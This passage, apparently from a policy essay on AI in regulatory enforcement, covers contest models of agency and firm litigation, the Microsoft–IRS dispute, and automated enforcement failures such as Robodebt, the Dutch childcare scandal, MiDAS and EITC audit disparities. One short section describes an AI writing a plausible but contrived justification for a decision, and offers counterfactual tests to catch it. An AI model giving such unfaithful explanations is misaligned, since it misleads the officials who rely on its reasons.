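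Caputo would rather use AI to make complicated decisions easier to examine, and he proposes three changes to the law. The first is a "Model and System Dossier" that records each AI system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. In the SEC's case, a judge could then see how well the model that flagged the company had performed, even if the agency had since replaced that model.

The second would require new procedure when a model update effectively changes the rule the model applies. Suppose an agency's model flags firms whose expenses are 30 percent above their industry's average, and a new version flags them at 20 percent. Thousands of firms would face a stricter standard that the agency had not announced. A firm, by contrast, can replace its own model overnight without consulting anyone.

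The legal threshold for public consultation affects how quickly an agency can update its AI. An agency could run the old and new versions on 10,000 past cases and consult the public only if more than, say, 200 results changed. If the threshold were ten, almost every update might need a consultation, and the agency would fall further behind the firms it regulates.

Caputo calls the third proposal "deference to audit". Courts would give weight to an agency's use of AI, rather than to its officials' expertise, if the agency had audited that use against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. He expects this to reduce the procedural burden because one audit can support many decisions. A $2 million audit spread over 100,000 decisions adds $20 to the cost of each, far less than paying an official to spend an extra hour explaining each decision. The proposal also seems compatible with *Loper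 Bright*, which concerned what statutes mean, not how well an agency establishes facts.

But high average accuracy does not show that a particular decision is right. A system that is correct 99 percent of the time makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, and deference could make those mistakes harder to overturn. People and firms would still need a way to contest their own cases. The dossier might also become one more document for a firm's lawyers and their AI to search for errors. They would probably find some, since most high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the information agencies must already report.

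### Whether AI makes procedure cheap

The duties to give reasons and hear the other side can expose an error before it affects thousands of people, a safeguard that was badly needed in the automated benefits scandals in Australia and the Netherlands. They also protect firms from officials who want to punish them for political reasons. But the same duties help guilty firms that can afford to use them for delay. In the Medicare case, insurers that had overcharged the government gained as much from the ruling as those that had not.

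AI could reduce the work these duties require without removing the duties themselves. It could sort 700,000 comments in a day, identify the new arguments and draft replies. It could also flag when an agency's final rule relied on an argument missing from the proposal, a check that might have saved the 2023 audit rule.

Firms can use AI to create more work for the agency. An agency has to respond to every significant point that commenters raise, and a firm's AI could produce hundreds, each with its own technical appendix. The firm has no duty to answer the agency's arguments.

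A capable AI can write a convincing justification for almost any decision, including one it reached for a different reason. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. An official who signs an AI's explanation without checking it could unknowingly give a contrived reason too.

Agencies can test to some extent whether an AI's explanation is accurate. If the AI flags a company and the stated reason is that its sales rose while its deliveries did not, the agency can change the delivery figures and see whether the AI still flags the company. If it does, the explanation is probably false or incomplete. When imposing a penalty, the agency would be safer giving a reason that does not depend on the AI, such as a supposed customer's statement that it never placed the order.

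## Why equal tools may leave unequal power

The fifth premise is that an agency with good evidence and lawful reasons can win if the company fights back. This may seem to follow from both sides having equally capable AI. If firms get ahead of their regulators by using AI, regulators with the same AI should catch up.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Antitrust Regulator* that he thinks antitrust regulators must use tools similar to those of the firms they watch. He mentions a study suggesting that machine learning could improve the detection of water polluters by 600 percent, but he claims only that such tools can improve on the status quo. Anyone who expects them to make regulators and firms equally powerful is assuming that the firms' advantage came from their tools rather than from money, time or political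 support.

### A contest between unequal budgets

Suppose an agency spends $20 million on a case and the firm spends $180 million. In a simple model of a contest, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the agency wins 10 percent of the time. If AI makes every dollar ten times as productive for both sides, the agency does work that would have cost $200 million before and the firm does work that would have cost $1.8 billion, so the agency's share of the effort and its chance of winning are still 10 percent.

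The agency is still much better off with the AI than without it. If only the firm had it, the agency's chance would fall to about 1 percent. In this model, giving both sides the same AI keeps it from worsening the imbalance but does not reduce the existing imbalance.

A fuller version allows for the strength of the case and for how much effort matters:

p = s × xʳ / (s × xʳ + yʳ).

Here p is the agency's chance of winning, x is its effort, y is the firm's effort, r measures how sensitive the outcome is to effort, and s is the strength of the agency's case. When s is 1, the case is evenly balanced. When s is 4, the agency would win 80 percent of the time if both sides made the same effort. If AI multiplies x and y by the same factor, p stays the same, but AI might also change r.

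| Sensitivity to effort (r) | Agency's chance in an even case | Agency's chance in a strong case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the merits count) | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 57% |
| 1 | 10% | 31% |
| 2 | 1% | 5% |

AI could raise r if the side that searches hardest nearly always finds the decisive argument. A firm that can afford nine times as many copies of the model as the regulator would then win almost every case, including most of those it should lose.

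AI could lower r if the amount of useful work in a case is limited. Suppose a case contains useful work that would have cost $150 million before AI, when the firm could afford all of it and the agency only 13 percent. Once AI makes the work ten times cheaper, both can afford all of it, and the firm gains nothing by spending the rest of its budget. The agency gains the most because it had less money to begin with.

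Whether equal tools leave unequal power probably depends on the dispute. Further analysis soon stops being useful when the question is whether a customer placed an order, but a richer firm can always commission another valuation when the dispute is over what a fair price would have been for something nobody has ever sold.

One way to test whether r is falling would be to have retired judges rate the merits of several hundred disputes without knowing what each side had spent. If r is falling, spending should predict the winner less well in disputes where both sides used AI than in similar disputes from before AI was used. A rise in the agency's win rate would not be enough evidence, because the agency may have used its AI to avoid weak cases.

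### What experienced litigants can do

Litigants also differ in how often they go to court. In his 1974 essay *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter distinguished "one-shotters", such as an injured driver, from "repeat players", such as an insurance company, which fight many similar cases.

A repeat player can spread its risks across many cases. Suppose 1,000 injured drivers each have an even chance of winning $100,000 from the same insurer. The insurer can expect to pay about $50 million in total, whatever happens in any one trial. A driver who cannot risk getting nothing might settle for $30,000. If all 1,000 do, the insurer saves about $20 million.

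A repeat player can also care more about the rule a case sets than about the money at stake. Galanter cites research on American car makers whose dealers sued them under a new law. A manufacturer could reasonably spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later disputes. Manufacturers could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight the other cases, so the courts mostly heard cases that suited the manufacturers.

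Galanter lists other advantages. Repeat players draft the contracts, keep records with a future lawsuit in mind, get to know court officials, build a reputation for not giving in, and lobby for rules that favor them.

He also considered how much a one-shotter gains by hiring a specialist lawyer, which is a fair guide to what equal AI might do. He thought specialists should close the gap in expertise but leave the repeat player's main strategic advantages: structuring the transaction, playing the odds and influencing the rules. AI might do the specialist's job for less money, but it would leave the same advantages in place.

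But a regulator is also a repeat player and has some of these advantages. Galanter reports that the US government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have taken to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought. Research summarised in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* found that governments have generally been more successful in litigation than businesses, and businesses more successful than individuals.

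These results are encouraging for regulators, but an agency that sues only when it is sure of winning can have an excellent record while leaving the hardest targets alone. The importance of experience is also uncertain. *A Classic at 25*, a commentary on Galanter's essay, objected that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing is important in litigation.

Even with equally capable AI on both sides, a large firm would keep at least two advantages over its regulator. The firm designs its transactions, and the documents that justify them, years before the regulator sees either. It can also campaign to change the regulator's powers much more freely than the regulator can. Galanter notes that regulated firms can threaten an agency with political opposition.

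### Cheaper disputes or bigger ones

If AI cuts the cost of legal work to a tenth, the cost of disputes could fall just as much. In the simple contest, the agency could spend $2 million and the firm $18 million, and the agency's chance of winning would still be 10 percent. Together they would save $180 million.

But neither side can safely cut its budget first. If the firm alone cut its spending to $18 million, the agency's chance would rise to 53 percent. If the agency alone cut its spending to $2 million, its chance would fall to about 1 percent. Both therefore have reason to keep spending as before and buy ten times as many motions, expert reports and replies. They would stop doing so only if the useful work ran out or a judge limited their filings.

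AI could also increase the number of disputes. Kolt expects AI agents to become "consumers of law" that make contracts for their principals and may sue when the other side breaks one. Many claims that are now too small to justify hiring a lawyer would be worth bringing.

With enough AI, a regulator that is weaker than a large firm might put pressure on it by pursuing every violation instead of a few examples. Galanter quotes a lawyer for welfare claimants who found that the welfare department could buy off a single claim before it set a precedent, but that a thousand claims forced it to change its practice.

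However, more claims mean longer queues if court capacity does not grow. Suppose a court can hear 100 cases a year and starts receiving 150. After four years, 200 cases are waiting, and a new one waits two years. Galanter argues that overload protects whoever already has the disputed money. In a dispute over a fine or a tax bill, that is often the firm.

Galanter expected faster courts, by contrast, to help claimants, who would no longer have to accept less to avoid a long wait. AI for judges and their clerks might therefore help a regulator more than better AI for its own lawyers would. Kolt notes that AI can already write opinions like a judge's, although this is very controversial. Neither Kolt nor Galanter measured how AI affects legal costs, so the arms race remains a prediction.

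### Microsoft and the Internal Revenue Service

A long dispute over Microsoft's taxes shows how a firm can respond when a regulator becomes stronger, though the IRS gained its strength from lawyers rather than AI. Most of the details come from ProPublica's very critical investigation of the company, *The IRS Decided to Get Tough Against Microsoft. Microsoft Got Tougher*. Microsoft told ProPublica that it follows the law and has always paid the taxes it owes.

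In 2005 Microsoft sold rights to its technology to a Puerto Rican subsidiary that owned a factory where about 85 people copied Windows and Office onto CDs. The accounting firm KPMG had helped Microsoft get a tax rate of between 0 and 2 percent there. The IRS calculated that the subsidiary would pay Microsoft about $31 billion over ten years and receive almost $70 billion in profits. At the 35 percent US rate, the tax on the $39 billion difference would have been about $13.7 billion.

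Such a deal has to be made at a price an unrelated buyer might have paid. The IRS thought this one was far too low. Its lead investigator, Eli Hoory, testified that Microsoft had assumed growth of 4 percent for tax purposes while telling investors to expect 10 to 12 percent. But no company of Microsoft's size had ever sold anything comparable to an outsider, so the right price was very much open to argument.

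The IRS had been examining the deal since 2007. In early 2012 a new unit, staffed partly by recruits from private practice, withdrew the agency's first findings because it thought they were too lenient. It then considered sending the case straight to court, bypassing the agency's appeals office, which had reduced the tax owed in audits of this kind by an average of 81 percent.

In May 2014 the IRS signed a $2.2 million contract with Quinn Emanuel, a leading litigation firm, which gave it lawyers as good as those Microsoft could afford. A month later, according to Tax Notes' *Microsoft Files FOIA Suit Against IRS*, the agency issued temporary rules that let contractors question witnesses. In October it served Microsoft with a "designated summons", a tool it had rarely used since 1996. The summons demanded 48 categories of documents and, once the IRS went to court to enforce it, suspended the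 deadline for finishing the audit.

Microsoft argued in court that only IRS employees could question witnesses, and that the agency had handed a public power to a private firm. The concern was reasonable, especially as Quinn Emanuel also represented some of Microsoft's competitors. In November 2015 Judge Ricardo Martinez ruled for the IRS but wrote that he was "troubled" by the arrangement. A week later, Law360's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* suggested that the ruling might lead lawmakers to ban such arrangements.

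In May 2015 Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate committee that oversees the IRS, told the agency to stop using the law firm Quinn Emanuel immediately. Microsoft was one of his top campaign contributors. That autumn Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce and others formed a coalition, which lobbied Congress to restrict the IRS's use of outside lawyers and designated summonses, and its power to bypass the appeals office.

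The coalition warned that the IRS might use the same tactics on small businesses. The agency had rarely used them on anyone. Between 2010 and 2019, it hired outside lawyers for one audit, issued designated summonses in two, and bypassed the appeals office in just over a dozen. By comparison, it completed about 18,000 audits of corporations with more than $1 billion in assets from 2010 to 2018.

At first the rules changed in the agency's favour. The IRS (2016) issued a final regulation that let contractors "participate fully" in interviews under an official's supervision. The Trump administration proposed to reverse this in 2018, but Congress wanted more than a change of regulation, according to Mayer Brown's *Final Regulations on IRS Contractor Participation in Examinations* (2021). Congress passed the Taxpayer First Act in July 2019.

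Under the U.S. Code, only IRS staff may now question a summoned witness under oath on the agency's behalf. Morgan Lewis' *Reflections During the Recess* explains that a designated summons needs written approval from the head of the IRS division and the agency's chief lawyer, and that the IRS must show it first made reasonable requests for the information. The Act also created a new procedure for bypassing the appeals office. To carry out the Act, the IRS (2021) limited which outside lawyers may see the records it obtains.

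Microsoft did not get everything it wanted, since the Act's restrictions were milder than the coalition's proposals. Its lobbying also doesn't deserve all the credit. The restrictions were part of a much larger bill that had overwhelming support from both parties, and the judge's unease suggests that Congress might have acted without any lobbying. Still, the Act restricted all three tactics that the coalition had opposed.

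A regulator with AI could face the same response. Suppose a new tool doubles the agency's effective effort in the simple contest from $20 million to $40 million, which raises its chance of winning from 10 to 18 percent. On a claim of $28.9 billion, this raises the firm's expected loss by about $2.4 billion. The firm and any others that might face the tool therefore have good reason to seek a law against it, and they gain more from such a law the more effective the tool is.

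In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) also expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He sees this as a reason to rely on general laws rather than special laws for new technologies. The Microsoft dispute suggests that general laws are vulnerable too, because the Taxpayer First Act changed the rules for tax audits in every industry.

The ban on outside questioners covers any "person" who is not on the IRS staff, and it is unclear whether it would apply to an AI. An AI is not legally a person, but a company could object that the AI's supplier is. IRS employees could presumably avoid the problem by asking the AI's questions themselves.

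The dispute is not over. In May 2017 Judge Martinez decided to read documents that Microsoft wanted to keep confidential, but he did not rule on them until January 2020. Microsoft then had until mid-February to comply or ask for a delay, according to Justia's *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation*. In September 2023 the IRS proposed $28.9 billion in additional tax for 2004 to 2013, plus penalties and interest. Microsoft said taxes it had already paid would reduce this by about $10 billion (Fortune, 2023).

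In its annual report that July, nineteen years after the audit began, Microsoft (2026) was still contesting the whole $28.9 billion claim. It planned to go to the appeals office and, if necessary, to court. If the appeals office made its average reduction of 81 percent, about $5.5 billion would remain. The full claim equals about 17 percent of Microsoft's pre-tax income for that year. Interest builds up on the unpaid tax, but Microsoft has had the use of the money in the meantime.

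AI would have helped the IRS review the more than one million pages that Microsoft sent it, many of them irrelevant in Hoory's view. But the IRS presented its first detailed findings in January 2014, and much of the time since has gone to fighting over the summons, waiting for the judge and pursuing the appeal.

The IRS became more cautious well before the law changed. In 2016 it considered a designated summons against Facebook but did not issue one, although time was running out and its examiners had not finished gathering facts. ProPublica found that the number of audits of the largest corporations that ended in disagreement had fallen from 185 to 25. Staff losses probably explain much of that fall, and Congress made it harder to reverse when it later withdrew enforcement money.

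### Powers that only the state has

The contest model leaves out the best argument on the other side, which is that a state has powers an ordinary litigant lacks. It can refuse a licence, obtain a court order to stop an activity, seize property, imprison managers and rewrite the law. A company can sue, lobby or leave, but it has no lawful equivalent of any of these powers.

A state that can use its regulatory powers may not need to match the firm's budget or its AI. For example, the threat to withhold approval of its new cars was enough to make Volkswagen confess to cheating on emissions tests.

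Congress used the same kind of power over Microsoft's offshore profits in 2017, when it made US companies pay tax on the profits they had accumulated abroad. Microsoft expected to pay $18 billion, and Congress did not need an audit to establish what a fair price would have been in 2005. But Congress also set a special low rate. Microsoft would have owed $45 billion if it had brought the profits home under the old rules. The power to rewrite the law belongs to the legislature, which may use it to help the firm as well as to act against it.

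Most of these powers work as threats, and a threat is credible only if carrying it out would cost the state less than backing down. If a violation does $1 billion of harm and suspending the firm's service would cost the public $5 billion, the firm can expect the regulator to give way. If a rival could take over the customers within weeks, suspension might cost only $200 million, and the firm would have to take the threat seriously.

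The balance of power also depends on who suffers from delay. A firm contesting a fine can keep its money while the lawyers argue, but a firm that needs a licence cannot start selling until the regulator agrees, so a long argument costs it sales. Licensing is therefore a much stronger power over a new product than over one that millions of people already use.

Prison is a serious threat to managers, however rich their company is. But prosecutors would find it harder to convict a manager who had left the details to an obedient AI. Seizures and court orders need evidence that will persuade a judge quickly, and the regulator's AI could assemble in days a case that used to take months.

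Officials also have to be willing to use their powers. Galanter points out that a repeat player has to maintain its credibility as a fighter. Firms have little reason to fear a power that an agency has left unused for fifteen years. When the IRS revived such a power, Congress made it harder to use. Even if officials can use AI to predict that a threat would probably work, they still face the political consequences of carrying it out.

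The size of the party being threatened also affects whether a threat to withdraw is credible. Galanter argues that such a threat is less effective against a larger unit of government, since a firm can leave a town more easily than a country. He adds that monopolies are protected in the same way, because their customers have nowhere else to go. The US government was able to break with Anthropic partly because OpenAI was ready to replace it within hours. If one developer's model ran the country's hospitals, banks and tax investigations, an order to withdraw it would stop them all, so the developer would have little reason to believe the threat until the state had a replacement.

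## Why automated enforcement has fallen on weak parties

The sixth premise is that a state with better AI will aim it at those who most need watching. But a regulator that expects a long fight with a large firm can pursue weaker targets instead, and the best-known failures of automated enforcement hit people who had claimed benefits or tax credits. These cases are not a random sample, since they became famous because so much went wrong. Automated systems may wrongly flag large firms too, but a firm with a legal department would probably get the mistake corrected before it became a scandal.

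### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people who had been overpaid social security. A person's entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight. The scheme took the tax office's income figure for a longer period, often a year, divided it evenly among the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Anyone whose figures did not match had to explain the difference. If they could not, the government demanded repayment and could take the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

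Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in a year by working full-time for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each. She claims no benefit while working. In each of the other 13 fortnights, she correctly reports no income and receives a A$500 benefit. Under a simplified rule, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

| | Income in each fortnight on benefits | Correct benefit | Benefit paid | Debt over 13 fortnights |
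|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$0 | A$500 | A$500 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$100 | A$500 | A$5,200 |

Averaging income is accurate for somebody who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of the year. The calculation needed only division and subtraction, not machine learning.

According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that income averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal to cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the government would not change how it assessed income.

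Tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, but each decision helped only the person who had appealed. The government did not challenge these decisions in court, where it might have lost in public. The welfare department in Galanter's essay had avoided precedents in the same way. By the end of 2016 the scheme faced heavy public criticism, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, but the government kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019, when it stopped while a test case was before the Federal Court.

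In 2020 the government reduced all the affected debts to zero. A first settlement in 2021 paid about A$112 million. The Royal Commission then published documents supporting claims that senior officials knew or did not care that the scheme was unlawful, and in June 2026 Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people have registered for a share of the A$475 million in compensation, according to The New Daily (2026). Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,750, and the last individual claims should be paid by July 2028. The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the scheme has cost it more than A$2.4 billion.

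### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefit in advance and had to pay part of the cost themselves. If they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit covers €9,000, and the parents can prove only €800 of their €1,000 share. The authority would demand the full €9,000 back because they could not prove the other €200. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019.

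From 2013 the authority also used a machine-learning model, trained on past claims, to predict which new ones were likely to contain mistakes. Officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores without knowing why they had scored high. For part of that time, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. A low income could also raise it.

The model caused only some of the harm, and perhaps not most of it. Officials also investigated whole childminding agencies and stopped payments to every parent who used them. One such case, in Eindhoven, began to expose the scandal. A lawyer for the parents fought the authority for years, the national ombudsman criticised it in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government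 resigned the following month.

Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so compensation alone has cost over a billion euros.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began letting MiDAS, a new $47 million computer system, decide fraud cases by itself. MiDAS also searched claims from the previous six years. It mainly applied fixed rules, which treated conflicting records and missing answers as evidence of dishonesty. When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and a missing or late answer could lead to a finding of fraud. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work.

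The penalty could be four times the supposed overpayment, so a $1,000 mismatch could become a $5,000 debt before interest. In describing the lawsuit it settled, the State of Michigan (2022) said the agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds without due process. The state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*.

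Claimants and their lawyers exposed the problem by suing in 2015. The state then found that MiDAS was wrong in 93 percent of the cases it decided without human review, as InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reports. A fuller review covered 62,784 accusations against 49,910 people. It reversed most of them and led to $20.8 million in refunds, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017).

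Refunds did not compensate people for the losses the debts had caused in the meantime. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement in a separate lawsuit over those losses (Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). It covered only about 3,200 people.

### Audits of low-paid workers in the United States

The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) gives money to American workers with low or moderate incomes, and most of it goes to those with children. In 2014 about 19 percent of taxpayers claimed it, but in recent years EITC returns have made up roughly 40 percent or more of individual audits. The IRS has reason to check them, since estimates suggest that about a quarter of the money is overpaid or goes to people who do not qualify. The rules are complicated. For example, a child must usually live with the claimant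 for more than half the year, and a live-in partner who helps raise the child may not qualify.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, examined about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The Treasury shared the data after a presidential order of 2021 told agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighbourhood to estimate the probability, b, that the person was Black. If Y is 1 for an audited return and 0 for any other, one estimate of the audit rate for Black taxpayers is

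Σ(b × Y) / Σb.

A return with a b of 0.8 therefore counts as four fifths of a Black taxpayer's return and one fifth of a non-Black taxpayer's. This mixes the two groups and makes the gap look too small. A second estimate fits a straight line relating the audit rate to b, which makes the gap look too large. The researchers checked both estimates against about 2.5 million voters in North Carolina, most of whom had stated their race, and concluded that the true gap lay between the two.

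The IRS audited Black taxpayers at an estimated 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. On the lower estimate, it audited 1.24 percent of Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent of others. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the earned income tax credit (EITC), although the IRS did not use race to choose these returns. It relied mainly on a computer program called the Dependent Database, which combined fixed rules with statistical risk scores. Among claimants who had underreported their tax by similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

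To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers, which showed how much tax people had underreported. They then simulated different ways of choosing which 1.45 percent of EITC claimants to audit, matching the IRS's actual audit rate for that group.

| Basis for choosing audits | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| IRS practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
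| Predicted overclaimed credits, in dollars | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Actual overclaimed credits, in dollars | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Predicted underreported tax of every kind, in dollars | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Actual underreported tax of every kind, in dollars | 0.74% | 1.63% |

A model designed to detect overclaimed credits came close to reproducing the IRS's racial disparity, while one designed to detect all underreported tax reversed it. The largest underreported sums came from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough to qualify for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim.

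An earlier version of the study, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), also attributed the disparity to the aim of minimising the no-change rate. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* (2023) reports that a model predicting whether a return was wrong by at least $100 selected more Black taxpayers, while a model predicting the number of dollars selected more non-Black taxpayers. The 2024 version revised this explanation, finding that predicting dollars instead of the chance of an error reduces the disparity when the model counts all underreported tax, but increases it when the model counts only overclaimed credits, as the IRS mostly did. Which dollars the model counts therefore matters more than whether it predicts dollars or the chance of an error.

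The IRS (2023) promised Congress that it would substantially reduce letter audits of these credits. The division that handles most of these audits started 86,521 in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53 percent, according to TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS also began developing two machine-learning models to choose which EITC returns to audit. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity, so it would be hard to tell whether the models had worked.

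### Why enforcement drifts towards the weak

People who claim benefits have to give the state details of their income, household and address, which it can check against wage records and birth certificates it already holds. A large firm, however, keeps most of the evidence about its own conduct, so the state has to ask for it. Automated checks on people who depend on the state are therefore the easiest to build. SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system, for example, needed no records from the people it flagged.

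Even when an agency has many records about a person, those records may be unreliable. Elzayn and colleagues found that the father was missing from the birth certificates of 53.6 percent of children claimed on Black taxpayers' EITC returns, compared with 36.9 percent of children claimed on other taxpayers' EITC returns. An honest claim by a father who is not named on the certificate is harder for the computer to identify as honest.

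Cost also steers audits toward weaker parties. An EITC audit costs the IRS about $370 if the return reports substantial business income and $23 if it doesn't, because the simpler audits can usually be settled by letter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the IRS says tight resources have made it concentrate on the cheaper audits.

The study by Elzayn and colleagues suggests how strong this incentive is. When returns are chosen by predicted overclaimed credits, the average audit costs about $33 and the average return has about $5,950 of underreported tax. When they are chosen by all underreported tax, these averages rise to about $345 and $10,160. The costlier audits find more per taxpayer but only about $29 per dollar spent, compared with about $178 for the cheaper ones. The comparison is rough because the underreporting figures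 come from thorough research audits, and an audit by letter would miss some of the underreported tax. Still, an agency that had to maximise what it found per dollar would have good reason to send letters.

However, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025), in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, found that an extra dollar spent auditing the top tenth of earners brought in more than $12, compared with $5 for the bottom half. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance*, found that face-to-face audits generally made people report more honestly afterwards, while letter audits sometimes had the opposite effect. An agency that looks only at this year's cost per case would miss both the higher returns from auditing top earners and the effects on later reporting.

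Poor people also rarely contest decisions against them. The average Robodebt claim was about A$4,100, and a lawyer could easily cost more. Some people could not answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In the United States, *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) found that the IRS often disallowed the Earned Income Tax Credit because people did not reply or sent too little evidence. Audited taxpayers were also less likely to claim the credit in later years. Some had presumably never qualified, but others may have given up money they were entitled to.

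A bad enforcement system can look good when people don't reply to its letters. If an agency sends letters to 100 people, of whom 30 have made a mistake and 60 don't reply, it may record at least 60 successful cases. Its no-change rate, the share of cases closed without an adjustment, would then be at most 40 percent, even though 70 of the 100 people had done nothing wrong. The IRS's audits of large partnerships look far worse by that measure.

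Politicians set many of these incentives. Heavy auditing of the EITC goes back to a 1997 deal in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit in return for tougher enforcement. In Australia, Scott Morrison, the minister who approved Robodebt's development, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". This kind of bias is harder to correct than a faulty model because the agency is doing what elected politicians asked.

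### What more capable AI would change

More capable AI would probably do most to reduce the cost advantage of weak targets. Computers already do much of the work in a letter audit, so there is less left to save. An audit of business income still takes a trained examiner many hours, and AI could do a lot of the reading and checking. If AI cut the cost of these audits to a tenth and left the simpler ones at $23, choosing EITC returns to find hidden business income would find about $280 for each dollar spent, slightly more than the $250 from the other way of choosing them.

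This calculation leaves out what happens after the audit, when a company can use AI to contest every finding. The full cost of pursuing the company may therefore fall by much less than the cost of examining it. The taxpayers in the example are also mostly small traders, so it is uncertain whether the same saving would make a large partnership an attractive target for an agency worried about its success rate.

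AI could also help weak parties contest findings. A free assistant could have read a Robodebt letter, recognised the income averaging and drafted an appeal. If a fifth of the 433,000 people had appealed, the government would have faced almost 87,000 cases, far too many to concede quietly one at a time. But people would benefit more if silence no longer legally counted as an admission, because an assistant cannot help those who never open the letter.

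AI can read contracts, company registers and other documents that older software could not use, which should make rich people and firms easier to examine. It can also read a benefit claimant's bank statements. A British law of December 2025 lets the benefits department require banks to flag claimants' accounts that appear to break the rules, for instance because they contain too much in savings. Whether AI narrows the gap in scrutiny between rich and poor depends on whose records the legislature makes available.

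More capable AI would probably strengthen the incentive to pursue large numbers of cheap cases. An AI that follows an agency's instruction to maximise recovered overpayments per dollar spent will select people who pay without arguing, whether or not they owe the money, and a better model would find more of them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) found a milder form of this problem in simulated tax audits. When models predicted whether a return was wrong, more flexible machine-learning models moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Using models to predict the amount of underreported tax instead moved audits back towards high-income taxpayers.

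### When automation has reached the rich

Automated enforcement has sometimes worked against rich people too. In 2024 the IRS began sending letters in more than 125,000 cases where people with incomes above $400,000 appeared not to have filed a tax return. Within about six months, nearly 21,000 of them had filed and paid $172 million. The method was cheap and relied on letters, much like an EITC audit. It worked because employers and banks had already reported these people's income and the IRS decided to check those reports.

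The SEC has analyzed the quarterly accounts it already receives from listed companies to find those that may have adjusted their figures to meet profit forecasts. The analysis led it to at least one large firm, the pest-control company Rollins, which paid $8 million in 2022, a small penalty for a company with annual revenue of more than $2 billion. French tax officials have had some success with homeowners, using software that examined aerial photographs and found about 20,000 undeclared swimming pools, worth around €10 million in tax.

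A change of policy can also shift an agency's audits toward richer people within a year. In the 2024 financial year, the IRS had extra money and instructions to concentrate on high earners. It started about 58,000 audits of people with incomes above $400,000, up from 35,000 the year before, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Audits of people with incomes below that level fell.

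The shift did not last. In 2025 the IRS lost more than a quarter of its examination and collection staff. It started about 43,000 audits of high earners, a quarter fewer than in 2024, while audits of everyone else fell by a fifth. Letter audits produced $7.7 billion in proposed extra tax, up from $6 billion, although the total from all audits fell. Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All* predicts that the agency will use more AI to choose its cases and will keep auditing tax credit claims, because they are easy to check by letter. The IRS estimated that it wrongly paid out $21.4 billion in refundable credits in the 2024 financial year, compared with a $696 billion gap between tax owed and tax paid on time for 2022. Underreporting by people and businesses accounted for $539 billion of that gap.

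### Whether automation was to blame

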